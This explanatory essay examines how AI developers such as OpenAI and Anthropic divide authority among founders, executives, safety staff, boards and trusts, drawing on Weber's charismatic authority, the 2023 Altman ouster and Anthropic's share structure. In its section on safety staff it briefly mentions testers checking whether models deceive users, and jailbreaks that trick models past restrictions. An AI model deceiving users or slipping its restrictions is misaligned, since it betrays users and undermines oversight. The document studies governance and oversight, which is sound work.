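# How AI developers divide authority between founder-leaders and operational or safety staff

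## The people and bodies that share authority in an AI company

The few companies that develop the most capable AI models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. Each has a founder-leader, meaning a founder who still leads the company or holds special control over it. Operating executives are senior managers responsible for operations, finance, products or people. Safety staff assess, reduce or advise on the risks of the company's models. A board of directors oversees them all, and at some companies a foundation or trust has a say in who sits on the board. How these people and bodies divide authority determines who, if anyone, can change a founder's decision.

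They all have an interest in whether a company releases a new model. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports that the company withheld it from the public but gave access to more than 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI faced a similar choice in September. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model could, with the right tools, attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the model would need stronger safeguards. Either company could have released its model earlier or later, to fewer customers, or with other protections.

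Product chiefs tend to be the first to feel the effects of a delayed release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, said in November 2026 that the first half of the year had been "pretty rough" because the company was barely competing for coding customers. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* attributed the recovery to new releases in the third quarter. For a finance chief, a release brings in income to help cover bills that are due regardless. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the company cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. Investors watch the same numbers. Mint reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought in its latest funding round.

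Safety staff know the most about what could go wrong, and launch deadlines put the most pressure on them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October 2026 essay that the company moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* also includes OpenAI's response that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Directors are responsible for the whole company but usually know less about a particular model than the people who built it. The founder-leader has to consider both the business and the mission that drew many of the staff to the company.

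People do not always hold the views their job titles suggest, though. A finance chief may fear a lawsuit more than a late launch, and a safety researcher may want a model released early so that defenders can use it.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever has the formal right to make it. A manager who signs whatever a trusted deputy puts on her desk has the first and has let the second go. (The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model of delegation on this distinction in 1997.)

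The decision to withhold Claude Mythos shows how hard it can be to tell from outside who holds authority. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow. This wording dates from July 2026, a few months after the Mythos decision. But Observer counted that decision among the first major ones made by Anthropic Labs, an experimental product unit under Mike Krieger and Ben Mann. Krieger and Mann may have worked out the plan and the CEO approved it, or the CEO may have decided and left them to carry it out. Different people would hold the real authority in each case, but the signatures would be the same.

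The News International briefly reported that OpenAI had cancelled a model after testing found safety problems, but it didn't say who made the decision. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show how much authority safety staff have. If they could have forced the cancellation, they have a veto. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and CEO, read the results and agreed with them, they have influence with him, which may count for much less when he disagrees. Cases of open disagreement are therefore the most informative, but companies also have the most reason to keep them private.

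### Four powers behind one word

"Authority" can refer to at least four powers: choosing leaders, making a particular decision, allocating money and computing capacity, and obtaining information. The same person rarely holds them all.

Choosing a company's leaders means appointing and removing its directors and, through them, the CEO. OpenAI's board used this power when it removed Altman in November 2023. Infobae's *Quiénes son Sam Altman y Greg Brockman, fundadores y creadores de ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that he was back within five days and has led the company since, so a board's real power to dismiss a CEO can be weaker than its formal power. At Anthropic, special shares split the power to choose leaders between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, Financial Express reported from the company's prospectus.

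The power to make a particular decision can be separate from the power to choose the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant development and deployment decisions, but the role carries no power to elect directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the board, yet it ordinarily receives a risk report after the CEO and RSO have approved it. The trust and the board must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

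Authority also includes the power to allocate money and computing capacity. Training new models, serving customers and testing for dangers all take computing time, and whoever allocates it decides how much of each the company can do. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, is its chief compute officer and oversees the infrastructure for training, according to Mint's *IPO*. At OpenAI, Brockman runs both product and computing infrastructure, which together have nearly 1,500 employees, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*. A safety team with the right to test every model can't use that right if it has too few chips to run the tests. Anthropic makes its RSO responsible for ensuring that the policy gets "sufficient resources", but doesn't specify an amount.

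Obtaining information is the least visible of these powers, but the others depend on it, because directors cannot object to a danger they have not been told about. Anthropic has committed to sharing complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, briefing the LTBT regularly, and updating the board every quarter on reports that staff may have broken the policy. Sharing the risk reports widely is probably the most useful of these measures, because colleagues who had read the originals could notice if an executive gave the directors a softened account. However, the policy is voluntary, and the board can amend it on a proposal from the CEO and RSO after consulting the LTBT.

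### What the ordinary corporate posts involve

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the CEO, approves the largest transactions and oversees management. Directors meet periodically and rely heavily on what managers choose to show them. The CEO runs the company between those meetings, picks the senior managers and settles their disputes.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This structure legally allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and Anthropic warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure gives safety staff no power of their own, because directors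 decide how to balance these interests.

The title "president" has no fixed meaning, so one has to look at who reports to the president to understand the role. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president and the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei, had the chief technology officer and the chief architect reporting to her in late 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). In August 2026 the company appointed a global affairs chief who also reports to her, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. She also chairs the board, so she holds a position that ordinarily ranks below the CEO and leads the body that ordinarily supervises him.

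A chief operating officer (COO) runs the daily business within limits that the CEO sets, and those limits can change quickly. As OpenAI's COO, Brad Lightcap oversaw business operations, partnerships, sales strategy and some coordination of research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Brad Lightcap?*. In April 2026 he moved to "special projects", and part of his commercial work went to Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. By late August Dresser had gone and Lightcap had announced that he was leaving, while Altman remained CEO. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Verge, described how Brockman's responsibilities grew with each departure until he ran OpenAI's day-to-day operations and answered only to Altman. Brockman called Dresser to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI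 Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

The chief financial officer (CFO) draws up the budget, raises capital and reports to investors. CFOs seldom have a formal right to stop a model, but they can slow a project by questioning its funding, and they tell the CEO what a delay would cost. The head of people manages hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. These decisions bear on AI risk because they affect how many evaluators a company employs and what happens to an employee who objects forcefully.

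### What safety staff do

AI companies divide safety work among groups with different jobs, though outsiders often refer to them all as "the safety team." Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend and study why models behave as they do. At Anthropic, this research includes alignment science and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. Model testers measure what a finished or half-finished model can do and check whether it deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon.

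Product safeguards are the protections engineers put around a model once people can use it. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of them on its policy updates page. The company limits who gets access, screens prompts and answers as they pass, has other AI models review conversations afterwards, and responds quickly when somebody finds a "jailbreak", a way of tricking the model past its restrictions. Security staff protect the model itself. They restrict access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and guard against theft by hackers or employees.

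The Astra release involved most of this work in sequence. Testers gathered evidence about the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the threshold the company labels "Critical", which required stronger safeguards. Testers have influence in such a case because their results determine which rules apply. The engineers who build the safeguards also have some, because the launch has to wait for their work. A researcher working on a long-term alignment problem, however senior, may have no influence over the release unless someone with a say in it asks for her opinion.

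A company's safety framework links test results to decisions through published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

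### Who holds the posts

These posts change hands every few months. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 during a reorganisation that joined the safety and research teams. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's post on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. OpenAI also had a separate head of preparedness, hired earlier that year to deal with severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the company hired Dali Rajic, previously president and COO of the security firm Wiz, to replace Dresser as chief revenue officer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026).

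In the table, a date in brackets marks information from before July 2026, so the person may no longer hold the post. "Not established" means it is uncertain who holds the post, though someone may still be doing the work.

| Company | Founder-leaders | Senior operating executives | Senior safety officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, CEO; Greg Brockman, president | Brockman; Sarah Friar, CFO; Dali Rajic, chief revenue officer | Mia Glaese, VP of research and safety; Saachi Jain, interim head of safety systems |
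| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, CEO; Daniela Amodei, president and board chair; five other founders | Daniela Amodei; Krishna Rao, CFO; Tom Brown, chief compute officer; Ami Vora, chief product officer (April 2026) | Jared Kaplan, RSO (2024); Jan Leike, alignment science lead (2025); Vitaly Gudanets, chief information security officer (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, CEO (2025); Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist (2025) | Lila Ibrahim, COO (2025) | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment (2025) |
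| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, CEO | Javier Olivan, COO (2025); Susan Li, CFO (2025) | Not established |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, CEO | Gwynne Shotwell, president and COO (2025); Bret Johnsen, CFO (2025) | Not established |

Several founders have also held operational, research or safety roles. Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, is effectively its chief operator, though he doesn't hold that title. Christopher Olah, a founder of Anthropic, leads its interpretability research. Daniela Amodei ran people operations and then safety and policy at OpenAI before she helped found Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *The woman behind Anthropic’s explosive growth*.

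The overlap matters most for Kaplan, a founder and Anthropic's chief science officer. AI Productivity reported that he became RSO when the company revised its policy in 2024. The governance rules of July 2026 describe the role but do not name who holds it. If Kaplan still holds it, the two people who must approve a risk report are both founders, and any dispute between the CEO and the RSO would be between co-founders with nearly equal shareholdings. At OpenAI, Glaese does not have a founder's standing if she and Altman disagree.

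## Charismatic authority: power that rests on a leader's personal following

Much of a founder's power over staff comes from what employees, investors and business partners believe about the founder, not from the company's bylaws. The German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of power charismatic authority, and most later research on charismatic leaders starts from his account.

### Weber's three types of authority

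Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. Authority is the narrower probability that a group of people will obey a command, and it requires at least some willingness on their part. People obey out of habit, affection or a wish to be paid, but Weber thought these motives too unreliable to hold an organisation together. Those who obey usually also have to believe that the person giving orders has a right to do so. He sorted authority into three types according to the basis of that belief.

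Under legal authority (often called legal-rational), people obey rules. They obey an official because the rules give her an office, and only within its limits. A finance chief approving a budget uses this type of authority. Under traditional authority, people obey a king or a patriarch because custom gives him his position, and custom also limits what he can demand. Under charismatic authority, people obey a leader because they believe he personally has exceptional qualities.

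Weber was interested in how followers regard the leader, not in whether he really has those qualities. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a charismatic leader while allowing that Smith may have been a swindler. In the pure type there are no formal rules, careers or fixed areas of responsibility. The leader calls people to the work and steps in wherever he finds one of them inadequate, so an executive has no protected area in which she can refuse him. But the leader has to keep proving himself. If he fails for long, and above all if his followers stop benefiting, his authority will probably disappear.

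Weber thought pure charisma could not last. In the chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, he described its routinisation, the conversion of personal authority into offices and rules. The followers want the group to continue, and the leader's staff want it even more, because they want secure positions and a normal family life. A few enthusiasts will live on gifts for the cause, but most people eventually need to earn a living from it. The group therefore acquires salaries, entry requirements and a regular income.

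Charismatic authority is hardest to maintain when the leader dies or leaves, and Weber listed six ways to replace him. The group can look for a person who shows particular signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The old leader can name a successor, or his staff can. The position can pass to a relative. A ritual can also attach the charisma to the office, so that a consecrated bishop has authority whatever his personal gifts. Weber added that succession seldom goes smoothly, because people remember the personal claims of the old leader and his circle.

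OpenAI's early history follows this pattern fairly closely. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In 2019 it added a business that could take investors' money. By 2023 it had paying customers, and its employees had a financial stake in its success. Weber warned that pure types hardly ever occur in real life, so the useful question is how much of a founder's authority comes from charisma.

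### Charisma, shares, office and expertise

A founder-leader can have at least three sources of power besides charisma. Shares may carry votes, which count whether or not anyone admires the shareholder. An office such as CEO carries formal authority until the board takes it away. Expertise gives colleagues a reason to defer to the leader on the subjects the leader knows, and other experts can check whether that deference is deserved. Charismatic authority is not limited to those subjects, so a follower may trust the leader's judgement on finance, politics and safety because of what the leader did in research or fundraising.

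These sources of authority are hard to separate because founders often have all of them, and a technical success can also serve as the proof that followers look for in Weber's account of charisma. OpenAI in November 2023 is an unusually good test because different people held them. A non-profit board governed the company, so no shareholder could elect the directors. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had expertise and a vote on the board. Altman returned as CEO even though he had lost both the office and his vote.

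### Altman's removal and return

The board had all the formal authority it needed. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The last three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI.

Much of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, dated 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors then asked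 him for evidence, he used a disappearing email to send them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He testified that he had fully believed her and later learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati also testified at the trial in May 2026. She was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of problems with honesty and candour rather than a single act, according to live trial notes by Robertson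 and Lopatto (2026). She also said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November. In their announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work. They gave no example. They made Murati interim CEO and removed Brockman as chair, but asked him to stay on as an employee. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

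Over the weekend the directors searched for a leader the staff would accept. At a meeting Sutskever described in his deposition, executives told them OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. The directors also talked to Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

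By then Murati wanted Altman back too. She, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon pressed for a new board. On Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as CEO. During the ouster, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied "Sam this is very bad", Fortune (2026) reported.

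Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, then hired Altman and Brockman for a new AI research team. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it too, although he was still a director. That morning Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replaced the others. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

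The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

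This account warrants caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, both owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Safety was also at least part of the dispute over candour, since one item in Sutskever's memo concerned whether a model had to go through internal safety review. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quoted Toner and McCauley as saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable.

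### Why the board lost

The reversal seems to fit Weber's theory, since almost the entire staff sided with Altman after he had lost his office and his vote. But Weber also noted that people can fake loyalty for personal gain, or submit because they see no acceptable alternative. The employees who signed the letter could have had any of these motives.

The best evidence for charisma is that Brockman and the three researchers left on Friday, before Microsoft had announced a job for anyone. Brockman's resignation is weaker evidence than the researchers' resignations, because the board had just demoted him. Charisma also explains why the employees demanded Altman rather than a more capable board or a different CEO.

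The final count of signatures is a poor measure of devotion to Altman. Sutskever signed the letter and voted for reinstatement after spending a year thinking about how to remove Altman. He told the court in 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. In his deposition he said that letting OpenAI be destroyed would definitely not have served its mission at that point, so he seems to have signed to save the company. Other employees may have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many had worried about retaliation if they did not support Altman.

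Money may also explain why so many employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return, including those who barely knew him. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal at risk. The sale is a weaker explanation for why they wanted Altman rather than any CEO who could complete it, unless the buyers had made their offer conditional on his being CEO. Company records could help settle this. If employees with nothing to sell signed as early as those with large holdings, the sale probably mattered less. The order of signing would be more useful than the total, since only about 25 people did not sign.

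The directors had to take the threat seriously because Microsoft was prepared to hire the employees who resigned. In a message that OpenAI published after his return, Altman wrote that Microsoft's leaders "were ready to welcome all of us". An employee who resigned could expect to do similar work, for the same boss, with plenty of computing power. Without such an offer, some of the 745 might have hesitated to leave.

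But Microsoft's leverage may itself have depended on Altman's charisma. Fanelli and Misangyi (2006) argued that research on charismatic CEOs had focused too much on employees and should also cover outsiders the company depends on. If Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, made the offer because he trusted Altman personally, then Altman's following extended beyond OpenAI. If Nadella only wanted to keep the researchers together, he would have made the same offer to Murati or anyone else they chose to follow. Microsoft's internal messages from that weekend would be the best evidence of his motive.

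The remaining rival explanation is that the board failed to explain itself. Nadella told the court that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman testified that the directors had told him little more than that he had not been forthcoming with them, Quartz (2026) reported. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without notifying key stakeholders. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which may be why nobody prepared a case for them.

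This silence left most of the staff to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. But it cannot explain why Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied the evidence, came to support Altman's return. Altman also kept his job when the memo's main accusations became public in 2025 and 2026, although by then OpenAI had a different board and a much larger business.

Altman's personal following most likely started the revolt and made him the only candidate, while the share sale and Microsoft's offer made the revolt nearly unanimous. A full explanation from the board might have persuaded some employees to wait, but it probably would not have been enough on its own, because the two people who knew most about the accusations changed sides, and losing them hurt the board most.

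The operating executives had more power in practice that weekend than the directors who formally supervised them, and they used it to support the founder. When he returned, Altman wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". Days earlier, executives had told the board that OpenAI would not survive without him. Both statements could be true if the executives were able to run the company but unwilling to do it for that board. A future board that wanted to overrule Altman would need a successor the executives would agree to work for.

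In March 2024, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and more board committees. These are steps towards what Weber called routinisation, because they give employees and directors ways to raise concerns without relying on the CEO's goodwill.

### Do charismatic chief executives perform better?

If charismatic CEOs reliably made companies more successful, boards would have a good reason to defer to them. The management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld argued for such an effect in his 2002 article "Three Cheers for Charisma". According to the blog post *Charismatic Leaders* (2002), he and his colleague Bradley Agle had studied 250 major US firms and attributed roughly 10 to 15 per cent of performance to the CEO's charisma.

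Four years later, the same two researchers published results that pointed the other way. *Does CEO charisma matter?* (Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2006) compared stock market and accounting data with 770 surveys in which senior managers rated the CEOs of 128 major US corporations, about six surveys per CEO. Companies that performed well tended to have CEOs who were later rated more charismatic, but higher charisma ratings did not predict better performance later, even when a company's environment was uncertain.

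Managers at a thriving company may well decide that their boss must be exceptional, and a study that measures charisma and profits at the same time would then find a link even if charisma contributed nothing. *CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance* (2004) has this weakness because it did not control for the companies' past performance. In the study, finance chiefs and heads of human resources rated their CEOs. Charismatic CEOs earned more, but their companies did no better on the performance measures, except that charisma was related to shareholder value under highly uncertain conditions.

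That exception might matter for AI companies, which face high uncertainty and need enormous amounts of outside capital. A founder who can persuade investors to pay more for shares can buy more computing power. But Agle and colleagues did not find a similar effect of uncertainty in their data, so the exception is a weak basis for predictions about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the effect of one person. *Reconsidering the Charismatic CEO*, in strategy+business, describes a study in which the CEO's charisma works by shaping how employees see the company and its values, and managers at every level have to act accordingly. The advantage would then depend on the managers as much as on the CEO.

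This research has limited relevance to founders of AI companies. The 2006 study covered major corporations, not young companies still under their founders, and it measured financial success. Charisma's effect on profits doesn't show whether staff are willing to contradict the boss. But if charisma mostly follows success, as Agle and colleagues' results suggest, a founder's following will be largest after a run of popular products. That would make it a bad time for OpenAI's directors to act when they did, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT, when Altman had just led share sales that tripled the company's valuation.

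### The case for and against a leader with a mission

A leader with a mission can recruit people whom money alone would not attract. Many AI researchers could earn a large salary at any of several companies, so a founder's purpose and reputation may decide where they work. Such a leader can also change plans quickly, because colleagues who trust the leader do not need to negotiate every change. Staff who joined for the mission may also accept less profit, for instance when a company holds back a dangerous model that customers would pay for.

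The willingness to forgo profit is probably the least durable of these advantages. Weber thought that people in a purely charismatic movement despised regular income, but that most followers would come to depend on it. When employees have shares to sell, a delay for the sake of safety costs them money, even if they still believe in the mission. They may also find it easier to persuade themselves that whatever raises the share price also serves the mission.

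The main argument against this kind of leadership is that people contradict the leader less. Sutskever was a co-founder, a director and one of the best-known scientists in the field, yet he waited a year and hid the discussions from Altman. A junior safety evaluator with doubts about a launch would have far less protection. Murati, who ran research, product and safety, testified that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both may have been describing an ordinary power struggle that also happens under uncharismatic bosses. Even so, the board was poorly informed and had difficulty acting on what it did learn.

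A company with such a leader also depends heavily on one person's judgement. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders believed no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sutskever had become more pessimistic by 2025, saying in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing this person will be "like choosing between different politicians".

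A mission can also give employees grounds to oppose their leader, since they can argue that he has betrayed it. Toner made this kind of argument when she told the executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. The executives appealed to the same mission when they demanded Altman's return. The mission was too vague to settle the dispute, and most of the staff sided with the person they already trusted.

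### Two founders who did not get their way

Musk was much more famous than Altman. Fortune reported that most of the potential jurors in their 2026 trial had heard of Musk, while fewer knew who Altman was. But Musk failed to get control of OpenAI's planned for-profit arm because the other founders opposed it, and he left the board in 2018. Altman testified that Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB, though Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit and had reason to describe it that way. In Weber's theory, charisma gives a leader authority only if the people who have to obey recognize it, which would explain why Musk's admirers elsewhere did not help him inside OpenAI.

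Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, is a better test of how much power a personal following gives a leader against an owner. Few executives can match his scientific reputation, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. Google bought the London company in 2014, and for years he and his co-founders asked Google for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and made Hassabis CEO of the combined unit.

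Demis Hassabis gained a bigger role and more computing power, but not the independence he had wanted for DeepMind. Google owned and funded the company, and could refuse his requests without his staff's agreement. However, it also chose him to lead the merged laboratory, which suggests that it valued his standing with researchers. He never publicly threatened to leave and take them with him, so nobody knows how many would have followed.

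## Votes, boards and trusts: who can remove a founder

Google could turn down Demis Hassabis because it owned DeepMind and so held its control rights, the legal powers over a company. The most important is the power to elect and remove directors. Others include the power to approve a merger and to amend the charter, the document that sets how many votes each share carries.

Removing a founder can mean taking away his job, his board seat or his votes. Directors can dismiss a CEO at a single meeting, but only the people who elect directors can take away a board seat. Votes attached to shares are the hardest to take, because the founder keeps them unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder with enough votes could lose his job and then elect new directors who would reinstate him. Sam Altman had no such votes in November 2023, so he needed the support of his staff and Microsoft to return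 as OpenAI's CEO.

### One founder with extra votes

Mark Zuckerberg has this protection at Meta. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. At that ratio, a founder who owns one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, has half the votes, because each of his shares carries as many votes as ten of the public's. Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025, and the company's proxy statement that year listed his voting power as about 61%. Meta's directors could dismiss him as CEO, but he could replace all of them at the next election. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, whose recent public offering concentrated power in him, The Straits Times reported.

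Founders who want this kind of control do better to arrange it before they sell shares to the public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, reports that the founders of the internet company Cloudflare are in Delaware's Court of Chancery because they tried to add it seven years after the company went public. A plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta faced a challenge in the same court this autumn.

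Hassabis has none of these protections. DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, so he can't keep his job by appealing to outside shareholders or winning a board election. Alphabet's managers can replace him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could overrule them, since together they held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025.

### Anthropic's seven founders and their single share

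Anthropic gave control of the shareholder vote to its seven founders as a group. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, describes five classes of common stock. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry none. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

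The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which gives it its power over the board. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters. According to thezvi, the number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The Class F, T and E shares carry no claim on profits.

The Legal 500 found that in the first confidential draft of the filing, the trust elected most of the board and the founders had no special vote. A later draft added Class F, the founders' share. Anthropic had raised most of its money by then, so its founders gained control of the shareholder vote at a stage when many founders are losing it.

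Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, regardless of shareholding, so any four of the seven can direct the full 50.1%, as Protos pointed out. Their holdings are small and nearly equal. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% of the company. If each founder holds 2%, four of them can outvote everybody else with 8% of the company. Their share of the Class A stock is somewhat larger because Class N is a separate class, but even at 3% each, the four would own only 12% of that class.

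Under Meta's ten-to-one rule, an 8% stake would carry about 47% of the votes, and that share would fall whenever the company issued shares or the founder sold some, while the 50.1% stays fixed. But Zuckerberg can use his votes alone, while Dario Amodei needs three of his co-founders to agree with him, or two others if his sister Daniela already does. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, has no vote in the group.

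Each member also gains power as the group shrinks. A majority still takes four votes when there are six members, but three when there are five or four, and only two when there are three. Two people could then direct a majority of the shareholder vote in one of the world's most valuable companies. The special share has no time limit and starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Because successors count, the founders may be able to keep the group going well beyond their own careers.

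If an even number of members splits equally, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportion as those of the other shareholders. For example, if three founders support a merger, three oppose it and the other shareholders favour it by 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1% also divides 60 to 40, so the other shareholders in effect decide the outcome.

A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times. That list does not include dismissal without cause, so a founder dismissed that way would apparently keep his vote. Whoever decides what counts as cause would therefore have a good deal of power in a dispute among the seven.

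### The trust's majority on the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Holders of Class F and Class A shares vote together to elect three directors. The founders cast most of those votes, so any four founders can choose all three. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats, and the draft filing left the third open. The trust elects the other four directors.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the design with that of the New York Times. The newspaper is the closest match for Anthropic's trust, because shares held mainly by a family trust elect about 70% of its directors and public shareholders elect the rest. But the newspaper's trust represents the owning family, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake.

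The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. If the board decides by simple majority, those four votes would be enough. But Amodei would still be a director, because the founders control the vote for his seat. Four of his co-founders could remove him from the board but not from his job, so removing him from both would also require the trust's directors.

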